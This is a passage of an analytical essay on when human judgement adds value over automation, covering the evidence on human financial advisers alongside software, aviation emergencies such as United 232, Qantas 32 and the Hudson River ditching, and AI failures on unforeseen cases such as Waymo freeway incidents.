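In a hybrid service, software chooses the portfolio, so researchers can study the adviser separately from the investments. The most detailed study, *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025), followed about 55,000 clients of a large US service between 2014 and 2018. An earlier version, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), identifies the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. On average, the clients were 64 years old and had $758,378 in the service. The algorithm drew up a financial plan and a portfolio, and a human adviser then explained them and helped with related matters such as tax and debt.

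The firm assigned new clients to advisers who had free time, regardless of how good the advisers were. This avoided a bias that might have arisen if clients had chosen their own advisers, since calm clients might choose calm advisers. For each client, the researchers rated the adviser by the percentage of the adviser's other clients who stayed in the service. They then compared clients of advisers above and below the median.

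After three years, 90.6% of high-retention advisers' clients were still in the service, compared with 86.8% of other advisers' clients. In any period, a client with a high-retention adviser was about 25% less likely to quit. Returns can't explain the gap, because the choice of adviser had no significant effect on clients' portfolios or results.

Part of the explanation is in the meeting logs. High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for low-retention advisers, and almost all of the difference came from meetings the adviser had scheduled. Clients of low-retention advisers spent about 16% more time on the service's website, perhaps looking for explanations they hadn't received from a person. Those who left were more likely to say they disagreed with the investment method or wanted to manage their own money, while clients who left high-retention advisers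 were more likely to mention cost or performance.

Greig and colleagues also estimated what a better adviser is worth to a client. In their model, clients learn from returns how good the algorithm is, and also get continuing satisfaction (or discomfort) from being in the service. The added satisfaction of having a high-retention adviser was worth as much as an extra 0.3% a year in returns, roughly the service's fee. Over a client's lifetime, this satisfaction and the extra confidence in the algorithm were together worth a one-off payment of 9.6% of initial wealth, with about 90% of the benefit coming from the satisfaction. They suggest that good advisers may relieve clients' algorithm aversion, or give them the kind of comfort described in *Money Doctors*.

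These estimates are less solid than the retention rates. Satisfaction in the model is inferred from whether a client stays, so a client who stayed because of a good sales pitch, or because she didn't want to disappoint her adviser, would count as satisfied. The firm certainly benefits when clients stay. By the paper's estimate, a high-retention adviser increases the value of the firm's future fees by about 0.26% of the assets it manages. Vanguard also had close ties to the research. Greig works there. According to a disclosure in a related paper by Rossi and Utkus, two of her co-authors, Utkus was on Vanguard's research staff until 2020, and Rossi is an unpaid consultant to the firm, a role that gives him access to the data.

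The bigger limitation is that every client in the main comparison had an adviser. The study can show that a good adviser keeps more clients than a mediocre one, but not how many clients would have stayed with software alone.

### Whether clients stay when markets fall

Advisers often justify their fees by stopping clients from selling everything in a crash. This also matters for the *Money Doctors* argument, because a client who follows an adviser's advice to hold more shares and then sells at the bottom would have been better off without that advice.

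In the Vanguard data, losses made clients more likely to quit, and good advisers reduced the effect. Among clients of low-retention advisers, the monthly quit rate was 0.45% after a month of gains and 0.58% after a month of losses. Among clients of high-retention advisers, it was just under 0.35% in both cases. The contrast is weaker when gains and losses are measured by a client's average return since joining. By that measure, losses raised the quit rate from 0.44% to 0.62% for low-retention advisers and from 0.33% to 0.43% for high-retention advisers. Among clients with losses, low-retention advisers therefore lost about two more per thousand each month.

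The timing of the meetings suggests how advisers keep clients. High-retention advisers met their clients more often in good times than low-retention advisers did. When markets fell, the low-retention advisers had more contact with their clients, but by then it was often too late to keep them.

None of this directly shows that advised clients sell less in a crash, because clients can quit the service without selling. Some who left kept their accounts with the fund manager and ran them themselves, and may not have sold any shares. Those who had had a low-retention adviser were 50% more likely to do this. The period also included a few sharp falls, but none as severe as those of 2008 or March 2020. A retired couple who held on through a 10% drop after a reassuring phone call might still panic and sell after a 40% drop.

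### Advice with and without a person

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank to make a comparison that the Vanguard data don't allow. They gave customers investment advice either from an AI system alone or from the system and a human banker, who had the final say. Involving the banker did not make the advice worse. It made customers more likely to follow the advice, especially for riskier investments, and they did better financially as a result.

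Yang and colleagues then tried to find out why. The banker's involvement mostly made the advice more appealing emotionally, and customers did not seem to think that a person and a machine together produced better advice. This emotional appeal is close to pure reassurance, and the larger effect on risky investments is what *Money Doctors* would predict. The customers gained because the advice was good, but a banker's involvement would presumably have persuaded them just as well to follow bad advice and lose money.

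Software alone can also get people to take more risk. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* describes research on a robo-adviser for workplace savings plans that proposes investments but leaves the decision to the saver. People who used it paid more attention to their savings, held more in shares and earned higher returns for the risk they took. However, they were less likely to follow its rebalancing alerts after shares had fallen, when rebalancing meant buying more of them. A human adviser may be most useful at such times.

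If software could calm people as well as an adviser does, it would be the better buy. Suppose a program charged 0.3% and lowered the client's a from 4 to 2, as the adviser did in the earlier example. Her position would then be worth 1.38% of her wealth to her, compared with 1.0% with the adviser. A fully human service is therefore worth its price only to the extent that it does something the cheaper one can't, and part of that may be ordinary expertise about tax or inheritance.

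### The 2026 surveys and who paid for them

In surveys, investors trust people far more than they trust AI. Vanguard surveyed 6,686 of its personal investors in June 2026. Almazora (2026) reported in *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard* that 54% to 63% of each generation highly trusted guidance from a human adviser, while 2% to 6% highly trusted a conversational AI. Some of this distrust comes from experience. Of those who had used AI for financial help, 37% said it had given them incorrect or misleading information, and another 44% couldn't tell whether it had.

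In a Gallup survey of 5,075 US adults in March and April 2026 (Newnan CEO, *More than Half of Americans Report Ongoing Financial Stress and Strain*, 2026), about three in ten had at least some confidence in AI's expertise at managing money, and only 3% had a great deal (Morga, 2026). Among affluent Americans surveyed by HSBC, 57% used AI for financial tasks. But 59% said financial professionals or institutions were the biggest influence on their latest investment decision, and 7% said AI was (InvestmentNews, *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust*, 2026).

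The accounting firm KPMG surveyed 2,123 US investors with at least $100,000 to invest, for an annual study sponsored by the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group for brokers and asset managers. Randall (2026), in *Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices*, reports that 88% of investors who relied fully on an adviser were satisfied, as were 87% of those who used an adviser and also traded on their own. The share was lower among investors who had no adviser. Among Generation Z, the youngest investors, the share who trusted AI as their main source of advice fell from 20% in 2025 to 10%.

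Most of these sponsors sell advice, including Vanguard, which in May described AI as a way to help a limited number of advisers serve more clients, and "not as a substitute for human expertise" (Vanguard, 2026). Edward Jones, which commissioned Gallup's survey, is a brokerage built around human advisers. *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones' David Chubak* (Rogers, 2026) reports that Chubak, an executive at the firm, took the low trust in AI as good news for human advisers. SIFMA's members also employ advisers. The results are probably honest, but a sponsor decides whom to survey and which number to put in the headline.

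Vanguard found that, among investors who had used AI, 32% valued human advice more as a result and 2.9% valued it less. Its headline was the ratio between these groups, about 11 to one, but about two-thirds of the investors said neither. SIFMA's study reported that trust in advisers as the main source of advice had risen from 50% to 52%, which is within the sampling error for two surveys of this size. The high satisfaction among advised clients is also hard to interpret, because dissatisfied clients tend to leave their advisers and so drop out of the group.

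Gallup's sample is the most useful for judging how many people want a human adviser, because it represents all adults aged 21 and over. Its results are less favourable to the industry. Kemp reported in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that three-quarters of Americans had looked for financial guidance in the past year. Of these, 73% had done their own research online, 35% had asked family members, 32% had consulted a professional adviser and 18% had used AI. So roughly a quarter of all adults had consulted an adviser. The rest may not trust AI, but they weren't paying for a human adviser either. Many presumably couldn't afford one, or had too little money for an adviser to want them as clients.

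In Vanguard's 2022 survey, more than 90% of clients with a human adviser said they would not consider switching to a digital service, while 88% of robo-advised clients said they would consider switching to a human. Being willing to consider a switch is weak evidence that someone will make one, though, and the robo-advised clients were still paying for a digital service when surveyed.

### Investors who prefer software

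Some investors already let AI trade for them. By late September 2026, customers of the brokerage Robinhood had opened more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents can trade, Almazora reported. The agents can use only the money in these separate accounts, and by default the customer must approve each trade, which guards against some of the runaway trading that has hurt professional firms. The number of accounts doesn't show how much money they hold or how many customers have turned off the approval requirement, but it does show that some people will risk money on software that most investors say they distrust. In Vanguard's survey, between 80% and 85% of each age group were uncomfortable with AI acting on their behalf.

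These early users are consistent with *Money Doctors*, which allows for investors who are happy to take risks without advice. Robinhood designed its tools for active traders, who probably would never have paid someone to calm their nerves. The brokerage Charles Schwab is aiming at more cautious customers with its AI assistant, Charley, which began rolling out in October 2026. Charley answers questions about balances and tax documents, carries out simple tasks such as adding a beneficiary, and can transfer customers to a human representative.

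Many people already think AI is fairer than human advisers, which is a better reason to doubt that people will always prefer a human. About four in ten AI users in Vanguard's survey rated chatbots above human advisers at avoiding conflicts of interest and giving unbiased guidance. This result is more believable because it runs against Vanguard's interest. These users also have good reason to be suspicious of human advisers, given the evidence on pandering and sales incentives.

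Human advisers can be biased even when they have nothing to sell. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) asked professional advisers and large language models to recommend portfolios for the same hypothetical clients. The advisers strongly favoured the portfolios they held themselves, though older and more experienced ones did so less. A client may therefore be paying for advice that reflects the adviser's own taste in investments. But the models' recommendations depended on how the researchers worded the prompt, so a company could tilt its chatbot's advice through the instructions it writes, without customers noticing.

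Many investors seem to have thought of this. In Janus Henderson's *Investor Survey* (2026), 75% of respondents were concerned that AI might give biased recommendations. The asset manager polled 1,000 affluent Americans, a different group from Vanguard's AI users, and respondents could be concerned about AI's bias and still think human advisers are worse. A chatbot from a company with no investments to sell may deserve its reputation for fairness. But if a brokerage owns the chatbot, a customer would need to know how the brokerage makes money from her decisions, just as she would with a human adviser's employer.

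## Failures that designers did not foresee

The second argument for keeping people in these jobs is that automation acts well only in situations its designers provided for, that some situations outside that range are very damaging, and that people can improvise in them. The argument rests on cases like a failing aircraft, where passengers cannot switch to an alternative. An investor with a biased chatbot, by contrast, loses money gradually and can switch to another adviser.

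Chris Lutat, a Boeing 777 captain and aviation consultant, defends a version of this argument in *If You Believe the Hype, We Should All Be Looking for Work*. He writes that it is impossible to automate aircraft systems to handle "every nuance of contemporary flight operations". He cites Missy Cummings, a roboticist and former Navy pilot, who lists among the lessons of self-driving cars that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. He also says that skilled crews rescue flights from unusual emergencies "all the time", but gives no figures.

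Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A person may be able to improvise but act too late, or do worse than the software would have done. That person is also at the controls on every ordinary flight and can make mistakes on those too. The strength of the argument depends on the kind of failure and what the person can do about it.

### Three kinds of failure

Engine fires are rare, but designers foresee them. They install detectors, extinguisher bottles and fuel shutoff valves, and they write a checklist. Pilots carry out the checklist today, but it requires no improvisation, so a machine could in principle do it. Such fires are therefore a weak reason to keep pilots.

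Combinations of failures are harder to plan for than single failures. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible sets of three, so nobody can write a procedure for each. Engineers instead keep backups separate and argue that independent failures will rarely happen together. That argument does not apply when a single event destroys several parts at once.

A design can also rest on a false assumption about how some part behaves. Backups don't help if they all depend on that assumption, and neither does software built on it. Pilots may share the assumption too, since they learn the aircraft from the manufacturer's manuals. If they have an advantage, it is that they may notice the aircraft isn't behaving as the manuals describe and try something else.

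An unforeseen failure is one for which the designers provided no response, even if they thought of it and decided it was too unlikely to matter.

### United 232

On July 19, 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet with 296 people on board when a disc in its tail engine broke apart. The DC-10's control surfaces needed hydraulic pressure to move, and the aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems so that it could survive the loss of two. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), fragments of the engine cut the lines of two systems in the tail, and the break-up tore away parts of the third. Within about a minute, the control surfaces had stopped moving.

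The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered a total hydraulic loss too unlikely to need a procedure. Crews practised losing two of the three systems, which still left them with working controls. But in 1985 a Boeing 747 in Japan had already lost all four of its hydraulic systems after a faulty repair gave way. Its crew tried to steer with the engines, but the plane crashed and more than 500 people died.

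The United crew had to work out the same technique for themselves. When the aircraft began a descending turn to the right, the captain reduced thrust on the left engine and the wings came level. From then on, the crew could control the aircraft only with the two remaining throttles. Unequal thrust turned the aircraft, and adding or reducing thrust on both sides made it climb or descend. An off-duty United instructor travelling in first class came forward and worked the throttles with both hands.

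The worst difficulty was the phugoid, a slow cycle in which an aircraft noses down, gains speed, climbs, loses speed and noses down again. Pilots normally damp it with the elevator without noticing. On United 232 each cycle took about a minute, and a change of thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have the intended effect, so near the ground the crew had to correct for where the aircraft would be half a minute later.

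The aircraft reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed. It was flying at about 215 knots and sinking at 1,620 feet per minute when its right wing dropped and struck the runway. The crash killed 111 people, and another died of his injuries a month later, but 184 survived.

The NTSB then had DC-10 pilots, including test pilots, fly the same failure in a simulator. They could control any one of speed, direction, rate of descent or touchdown point, but controlling all of them at once was virtually impossible. The Board concluded that training would not have helped, that nobody could have landed the aircraft successfully on a runway, and that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

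United 232 is one of the strongest cases for keeping pilots. The autopilot of 1989 depended on the same hydraulic systems as the pilots, and those had failed, so without a crew everyone on board would almost certainly have died. But improvisation often fails, as it did on the 747 that crashed in Japan, and people remember the successes better.

In 1990, after the failure, the FAA ordered airlines to fit every DC-10 with a valve that closes automatically when hydraulic fluid runs low, which keeps enough of one system working to steer the plane. NASA also developed software that steers by engine thrust, and in 1995 a test pilot used it to land an MD-11, the DC-10's successor. Removing the pilot would therefore have different consequences today than in 1989. A person is most useful the first time a failure happens, before engineers have responded to it.

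### Qantas 32

On November 4, 2010, an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. Four minutes after take-off the crew heard two bangs. An oil pipe in one engine had cracked, the leaking oil had caught fire, and a turbine disc had come loose from its shaft, sped up and burst. *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official report, lists about 650 damaged wires. The crew lost some or all use of the brakes, flight controls, hydraulics, electrical supply and fuel system.

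All three kinds of failure contributed. Regulators had foreseen that an engine disc might burst, and required designers to limit the damage. But their guidance mostly had designers consider one large fragment at a time. On Qantas 32, one fragment cut wiring in the wing, and another cut backup wiring in the belly for some of the same systems.

Rolls-Royce had fitted the engine with a system to stop the low-pressure turbine from overspeeding if its shaft broke. It left this system out for the intermediate-pressure turbine because it expected the engine's own behaviour to prevent a dangerous overspeed there. That assumption was wrong, and the turbine disc accelerated until it broke apart.

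The aircraft's fault monitor, a computer that displays each problem with a procedure for dealing with it, now produced a flood of messages. The crew decided that the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they circled near the airport for about 50 minutes while they worked through the procedures. When more fuel-system messages appeared, they departed from the procedures and chose not to transfer any more fuel, because they didn't know whether the fuel system was intact.

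The extra pilots in the cockpit also had trouble calculating the landing distance. They entered nine failed systems and the aircraft's maximum landing weight into a program, but got no result, because at that weight the program added a safety margin for each failed system. When they entered the true weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, the program added the margin only once and showed that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres of runway left. The program had calculated that a heavier aircraft needed less runway, a flaw that its designers presumably hadn't noticed.

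The captain tested how the aircraft handled before starting the approach, and landed with about 150 metres of runway to spare. Fuel was leaking near hot brakes, and the crew could not shut down one engine. They judged it safer to keep the passengers on board until stairs arrived than to send them down the slides. Firefighters stopped the engine with foam three hours after the landing. Nobody on board was hurt.

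The crew's role is easy to exaggerate. The autopilot still worked, and the captain used it for most of the flight, although it disconnected twice during the approach. The ATSB found that the crew followed standard procedures and that the aircraft had enough redundancy left to fly and land safely. Five pilots were in the cockpit because of a training exercise, but the ATSB thought the usual captain and first officer would probably have managed in much the same way.

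The crew mainly contributed judgement about which instructions still made sense. An automatic system could have flown the approach and carried out most of the procedures, but it would also have needed to recognise that a fuel transfer was risky in a damaged wing, or that a missing result didn't mean a landing was impossible. It is hard to say whether mistakes on those points would have been fatal.

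As with United 232, the accident led to a technical fix. Rolls-Royce wrote software that detects the overheating and the sudden slowing of the compressor, then cuts off the fuel before the disc can reach a dangerous speed. All of these engines had the software by December 6, about a month after the accident.

### Time to think, and somewhere to stop

Both crews had time to improvise. The United crew used their 44 minutes to learn how the aircraft responded to thrust, and the Qantas crew were in the air for an hour and three-quarters after the failure. The pilots in the 2009 Hudson River ditching had only a few minutes. Nobody can improvise in two seconds. A well-drilled reaction may still help, but engineers can automate that kind of response if they have foreseen the need for it.

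A person also has to spend some of the available time working out what has happened. Someone who has been watching the instruments needs less time for this than someone who has just come back from a rest, and a pilot who is out of practice may need more than either.

How much a person can help also depends on whether the system can stop safely, as a lift can but an airliner in flight can't. If it can, the designers don't have to foresee every failure, because they only need a reliable sign that something is wrong. An exchange, for example, can halt trading in a share before anyone knows why its price collapsed. A person can then look for the cause without hurrying, and may not need to be on site. When there is very little time, an automatic stop is usually better than a human one.

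A person on board is most likely to help when stopping is impossible but there are at least several minutes to think, as on United 232. If there are only seconds, the person can help only if they already know the situation and have practised the response.

A driverless car that meets a situation it can't handle can often pull over on a city street and wait for help, but stopping in a freeway lane or among road workers may be more dangerous than carrying on.

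### Thirty million flights

Flying aircraft without pilots and counting the crashes could settle the argument, but it would take a long time, as would winning over passengers through a good safety record. If every flight has the same small probability p of crashing, the chance of n flights without a crash is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n flights without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is therefore about 3/n.

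It takes 30 million flights without a crash to show that the rate is below one in 10 million. The 500-aircraft fleet in the earlier example would need almost 33 years to complete that many. If one aircraft crashed during that time, the requirement would rise to about 47 million flights.

The calculation also holds only if the software and flying conditions stay the same. Developers often change software, and a new version can introduce a new fault. A strict regulator would restart the count after each major change, although ignoring the old record completely would be unreasonable.

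Simulators can run millions of flights cheaply and try random combinations of failures that no engineer would have thought of. They are much less useful for finding an aircraft designer's false assumptions, because the people who build the simulator usually share them. For example, a simulation of the A380's engine based on Rolls-Royce's original understanding would not have shown the disc bursting.

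Regulators already accept failure rates too low to test. According to the ATSB, the European standard for the A380's engines required that dangerous debris escape no more than once in 100 million hours of operation. By the statistical rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take 300 million engine hours without such a failure. The engine that failed on Qantas 32 had run for 6,314 hours. Manufacturers have to predict these rates from tests of individual parts and assumptions about how the parts behave. The prediction fails if an assumption is wrong or a factory makes the parts incorrectly. Rolls-Royce eventually took 40 engines out of service because the walls of their oil pipes were too thin.

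A pilotless airliner might still be safer than a crewed one from its first day, but nobody could prove that quickly, while airliners with two pilots already have a long record. A cautious regulator therefore has good reason to keep the pilots until there is better evidence, even at the risk of delaying an improvement.

### AI that responds to the unexpected

The first premise, that automation acts well only in situations its designers provided for, fairly describes a conventional autopilot but is less true of current AI. A model trained on a huge number of examples will respond to situations nobody programmed it for, and often respond well.

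Driverless taxis are the best evidence from the road that automation can handle situations its designers did not foresee. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Fortune reported on an analysis by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, of more than 270 million miles through June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, even though no programmer could have written a rule for everything that happens in that much traffic.

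Injury crashes are common enough for 270 million miles to be a meaningful test, but deaths are much rarer. At the overall US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers covering that distance would be involved in about three deaths on average, so the record is still short for judging the worst crashes.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Fortune reported that in another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways but still allowing them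 on other streets. Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Driverless cars can fail at a closed lane, even though their designers know about roadworks and a learner driver can recognise a row of cones. Software that does better than people on average can therefore still do badly in a situation that people find easy, and its average performance doesn't show which situation that will be.

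The incident also shows a weakness of large fleets. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, as these three did. Human drivers sometimes follow each other into trouble, but thousands of them don't share one driver's misunderstanding. But a company can correct every car at once, or withdraw them all from freeways while it looks for a solution.

General-purpose models have similar gaps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four variations on one task. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. But if each question were asked four times, those models would answer every variation in a set correctly every time for an estimated 85.8% of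 sets, on average.

If mistakes happened at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 out of 16 only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual result is better because mistakes cluster on particular questions. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. The models got that version wrong on 78 of 108 tries and made only 11 mistakes on the other three versions combined. These models came from three different companies, so an airline that used one model to check another might find both wrong on the same question.

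The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so these numbers do not estimate how often AI fails in everyday use. People answered 90.8% of the questions correctly on a single try, fewer than the best models, and nobody tested how consistent they were. An aircraft manufacturer would also not simply connect a chatbot to the controls. A driverless car already has sensors and specialised software that these models lack.

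The types of mistake are more informative than the scores. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses. In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. This tendency is worrying in an emergency because an unforeseen failure may at first look like a familiar one.

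The first premise therefore needs to be weaker. Current AI can respond well to many situations its designers never considered, but the designers can't predict which ones it will get wrong. Further progress in AI may weaken the premise more, though it still matters for an aircraft, where one bad response can be fatal.

Kelly and colleagues found that people and models tend to struggle with different tasks. This is a better reason to keep a person than the idea that people are generally good at handling surprises. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Across 19 types of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

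If the same is true in a cockpit, a person could catch mistakes that a second computer would repeat. Suppose the software is wrong in 3% of unusual situations and the pilot in 9%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 0.27% of those situations. But when the two disagree, someone has to decide which is right, and a pilot who always overrules the software would raise the error rate from 3% to 9%. The pair does better than the software alone only if the pilot can usually tell when the software is wrong and has time to act.

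## The 2009 Hudson River ditching

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 left New York's LaGuardia Airport for Charlotte, North Carolina, with 150 passengers and five crew. About two minutes after take-off, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust from both engines. The pilots ditched the plane (deliberately landed it on water) in the Hudson River, and all 155 people survived. People often cite the flight as a reason to keep pilots. It is a useful case because investigators used a simulator to test whether the crew could have reached a runway instead.

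### Three and a half minutes

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). The first officer, who was flying, had more than 15,000 hours in the air but only 37 in an A320. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had nearly 20,000 hours, including 4,765 in A320s. They had first flown together three days earlier.

At 3:27:10 p.m. the captain said "birds", and a second later the cockpit recorder picked up a series of thumps. The aircraft was about 2,800 feet above the ground and four and a half miles from LaGuardia. Each engine took in at least two geese weighing about eight pounds apiece, and one goose in each engine reached the core, the inner part that burns fuel and drives the fan. The left fan slowed from 82% of full speed to 35%, and the right fan to 15%.

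Five seconds after the word "birds", the captain said that both engines were losing speed. At eight seconds he switched on the ignition, and at 11 he started the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small extra engine that generates electricity. At 13 seconds he took over the controls. At 18 seconds he asked for the checklist for losing both engines, which the first officer already had out. At 22 seconds the captain began a distress call to say that they were turning back towards LaGuardia.

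The aircraft had kept climbing to about 3,060 feet as it lost speed, and was now descending. At 55 seconds the controller offered LaGuardia's runway 13. The captain replied that they couldn't take it and might end up in the Hudson. Half a minute later he turned down a second LaGuardia runway. When the controller offered a third, the captain said he wasn't sure they could reach any runway, and asked about Teterboro, an airport across the river in New Jersey.

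At 113 seconds he agreed to try for Teterboro, and eight seconds later he told the passengers to brace for impact. The controller gave him a runway there, but by then he had ruled out the airport. At 138 seconds he said, "We're gonna be in the Hudson." He had thought of the river after one minute but didn't commit to it until more than a minute later.

The first officer extended the flaps at about 270 feet. Twenty-two seconds before the aircraft hit the water, the captain asked if he had any ideas, and he answered, "Actually not." The aircraft hit the water 213 seconds after the captain saw the birds. It was flying at 125 knots and descending at 12.5 feet per second, and the impact broke open the underside of the rear fuselage. Four passengers and a flight attendant were seriously injured.

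### A checklist for a higher altitude

Airbus had foreseen that both engines might fail, but not as low as 2,800 feet, where they failed on this flight. It wrote the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time, and had never considered writing one for low altitude. US Airways also trained its pilots for high-altitude failures, in a simulator exercise that began at 25,000 feet and always ended with one engine running again. Pilots never practised ditching in the simulator.

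A double engine failure was one of six emergencies for which pilots had to use a paper handbook instead of the procedures on the aircraft's fault monitor. The first officer recognised this at once because he had just finished his A320 training.

The checklist had three parts, with the instructions for ditching in the last. The crew got through nine of the 15 steps in the first part, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214 US Airways Flight 1549, N106US*. One step was to fly at 300 knots so that the airflow would help restart the engines, but after the strike they never exceeded 214 knots. The first officer then spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them. This could not have worked, because the engines were still burning fuel and the problem was broken parts inside them, but the pilots had no way of knowing that. The Navy and NASA had both begun work on engine computers that could diagnose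 such damage, but dropped it for lack of money.

Starting the APU was the 11th step on the checklist, and the crew got only as far as the ninth. The captain started it early and out of order, and the NTSB concluded that this improved the outcome. An A320 engine can drive its generator only when its core turns at no less than about 54% of full speed. The right engine was already far below that. The left core was still at 83% when the first officer switched that engine off to try a restart, 76 seconds before touchdown, and within ten seconds it had fallen to 39%. The restart attempt could not have helped, and it left the aircraft without its last engine-driven generator. Because the APU was running, the flight computers kept their main power supply and all their protections.

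Starting the auxiliary power unit (APU) was good judgement under pressure, which is what we would expect if the case for keeping pilots is right. It is also easy to automate, because an engineer who has read about Flight 1549 can write a rule that starts the APU whenever both engines lose thrust. As with United 232 and Qantas 32, human judgement was most useful the first time the problem arose, before anyone had automated the response.

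### Flight computers and the touchdown

On an A320, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and keep the aircraft within safe limits. For example, however far back the pilot pulls the stick, the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Sullenberger pulled the stick all the way back in the last 50 feet of the descent, and the aircraft did not stall.

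The same protection also weakened his flare, because the computers reduced the effect of his nose-up commands below 100 feet. The aircraft touched down at an angle of attack of 13° to 14°, below the 17.5° maximum for its weight and flap setting. Airbus's training had not covered this effect. It is hard to say how much gentler the touchdown would have been without the protection, since the aircraft was already low on airspeed.

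The captain was partly responsible for that lack of speed. He thought he had kept to the best gliding speed and then stayed safely above the minimum, but the flight recorder shows that he flew slower than he intended for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall, so he had less energy to slow the descent at the end. The NTSB attributed the error partly to stress and an excessive workload.

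The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but terrain warnings take priority over it. The crew heard 15 terrain and height alerts in the last minute and a half, which probably blocked the low-speed warning. The automation repeatedly issued "pull up" warnings even though the pilots intended to land on the river. However, autopilots are good at holding a chosen speed in a glide, and a suitable one might have done it better than the captain, who was also talking to a controller and looking for somewhere to land.

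Airbus had shown that the fuselage could survive a ditching if the aircraft descended at no more than 3.5 feet per second. Flight 1549 hit the water descending more than three times as fast, with nearly 13 times the vertical energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. Investigators used a simulator to test whether other pilots would have done better. The pilots started 1,500 feet above the river at 200 knots, without engine power, and tried to touch down on a path 0.5° below the horizontal, as the certification assumed.

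They made 14 attempts, and the investigators discarded two because of poor data. In 11 of the other 12, the flight path was between 1.5° and 3.6° below the horizontal, compared with 3.4° for Flight 1549. The only pilot to meet the target was an Airbus test pilot, who came in fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and let the speed drop until the aircraft settled. The NTSB concluded that an average pilot is unlikely to meet all of Airbus's ditching limits without engine power, and that nobody had checked whether pilots could do so before certifying the aircraft. It recommended requiring manufacturers to show that pilots can meet such limits without exceptional skill.

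Sullenberger's touchdown was therefore at the steep end of the range of simulator touchdowns. The comparison is hard on him, because the simulator pilots knew what was coming and could not get hurt. But it suggests that the crew's main achievement was choosing the river and reaching it under control, and that the landing itself was not extraordinary. A computer programmed with the test pilot's technique might well have hit the water more gently.

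### Could they have reached a runway?

In April 2009 the investigators spent three days at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse, with representatives of Airbus, US Airways, the airline's pilots' union and the French accident investigation bureau. They set up the simulator with the weather, weight and flight path of Flight 1549. In the main test, pilots started just before the engines failed and turned towards an airport immediately afterwards. They made 20 runs, and the investigators discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. The other 15 went as follows:

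| Runway | Runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

An immediate turn worked 53% of the time, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

No real crew could have turned so quickly, because the pilots first had to realise that both engines had failed and then decide what to do. To allow for this, the investigators made a single run in which the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13, and it failed. It is unclear from their report whether the 15 runs include this one. If they do, immediate turns worked in eight of the other 14.

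Press accounts made a return sound easier. CBS News reported that pilots in the simulator had repeatedly landed back at LaGuardia. Seven attempts to land there succeeded, but six others failed. CBS also quoted Airbus's submission to the investigators, which called a return to runway 13 "technically feasible" and the river "the most appropriate decision".

The final report agreed with Airbus about the river, concluding that it "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable". The NTSB said in its press release that the report had validated the captain's decision. The delayed run is weak evidence for such a firm conclusion, because a single attempt could easily fail even if a delayed return would have worked half the time.

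The immediate turns are better evidence in the captain's favour. Pilots who knew what was about to happen and reacted at once still missed the runway in almost half the runs. Suppose a failed attempt kills everyone on board and a successful one saves everyone. With a 53% chance of success, the river is the better choice if the captain can expect more than 53% of the people on board to survive a ditching. His real chance of reaching a runway was lower because of the delay, which lowers that threshold. The NTSB noted that a direct return would have crossed Manhattan, and the risk to people on the ground lowers the threshold further. Some failed attempts would have left survivors, which raises it, though probably not by enough to make turning back the better choice.

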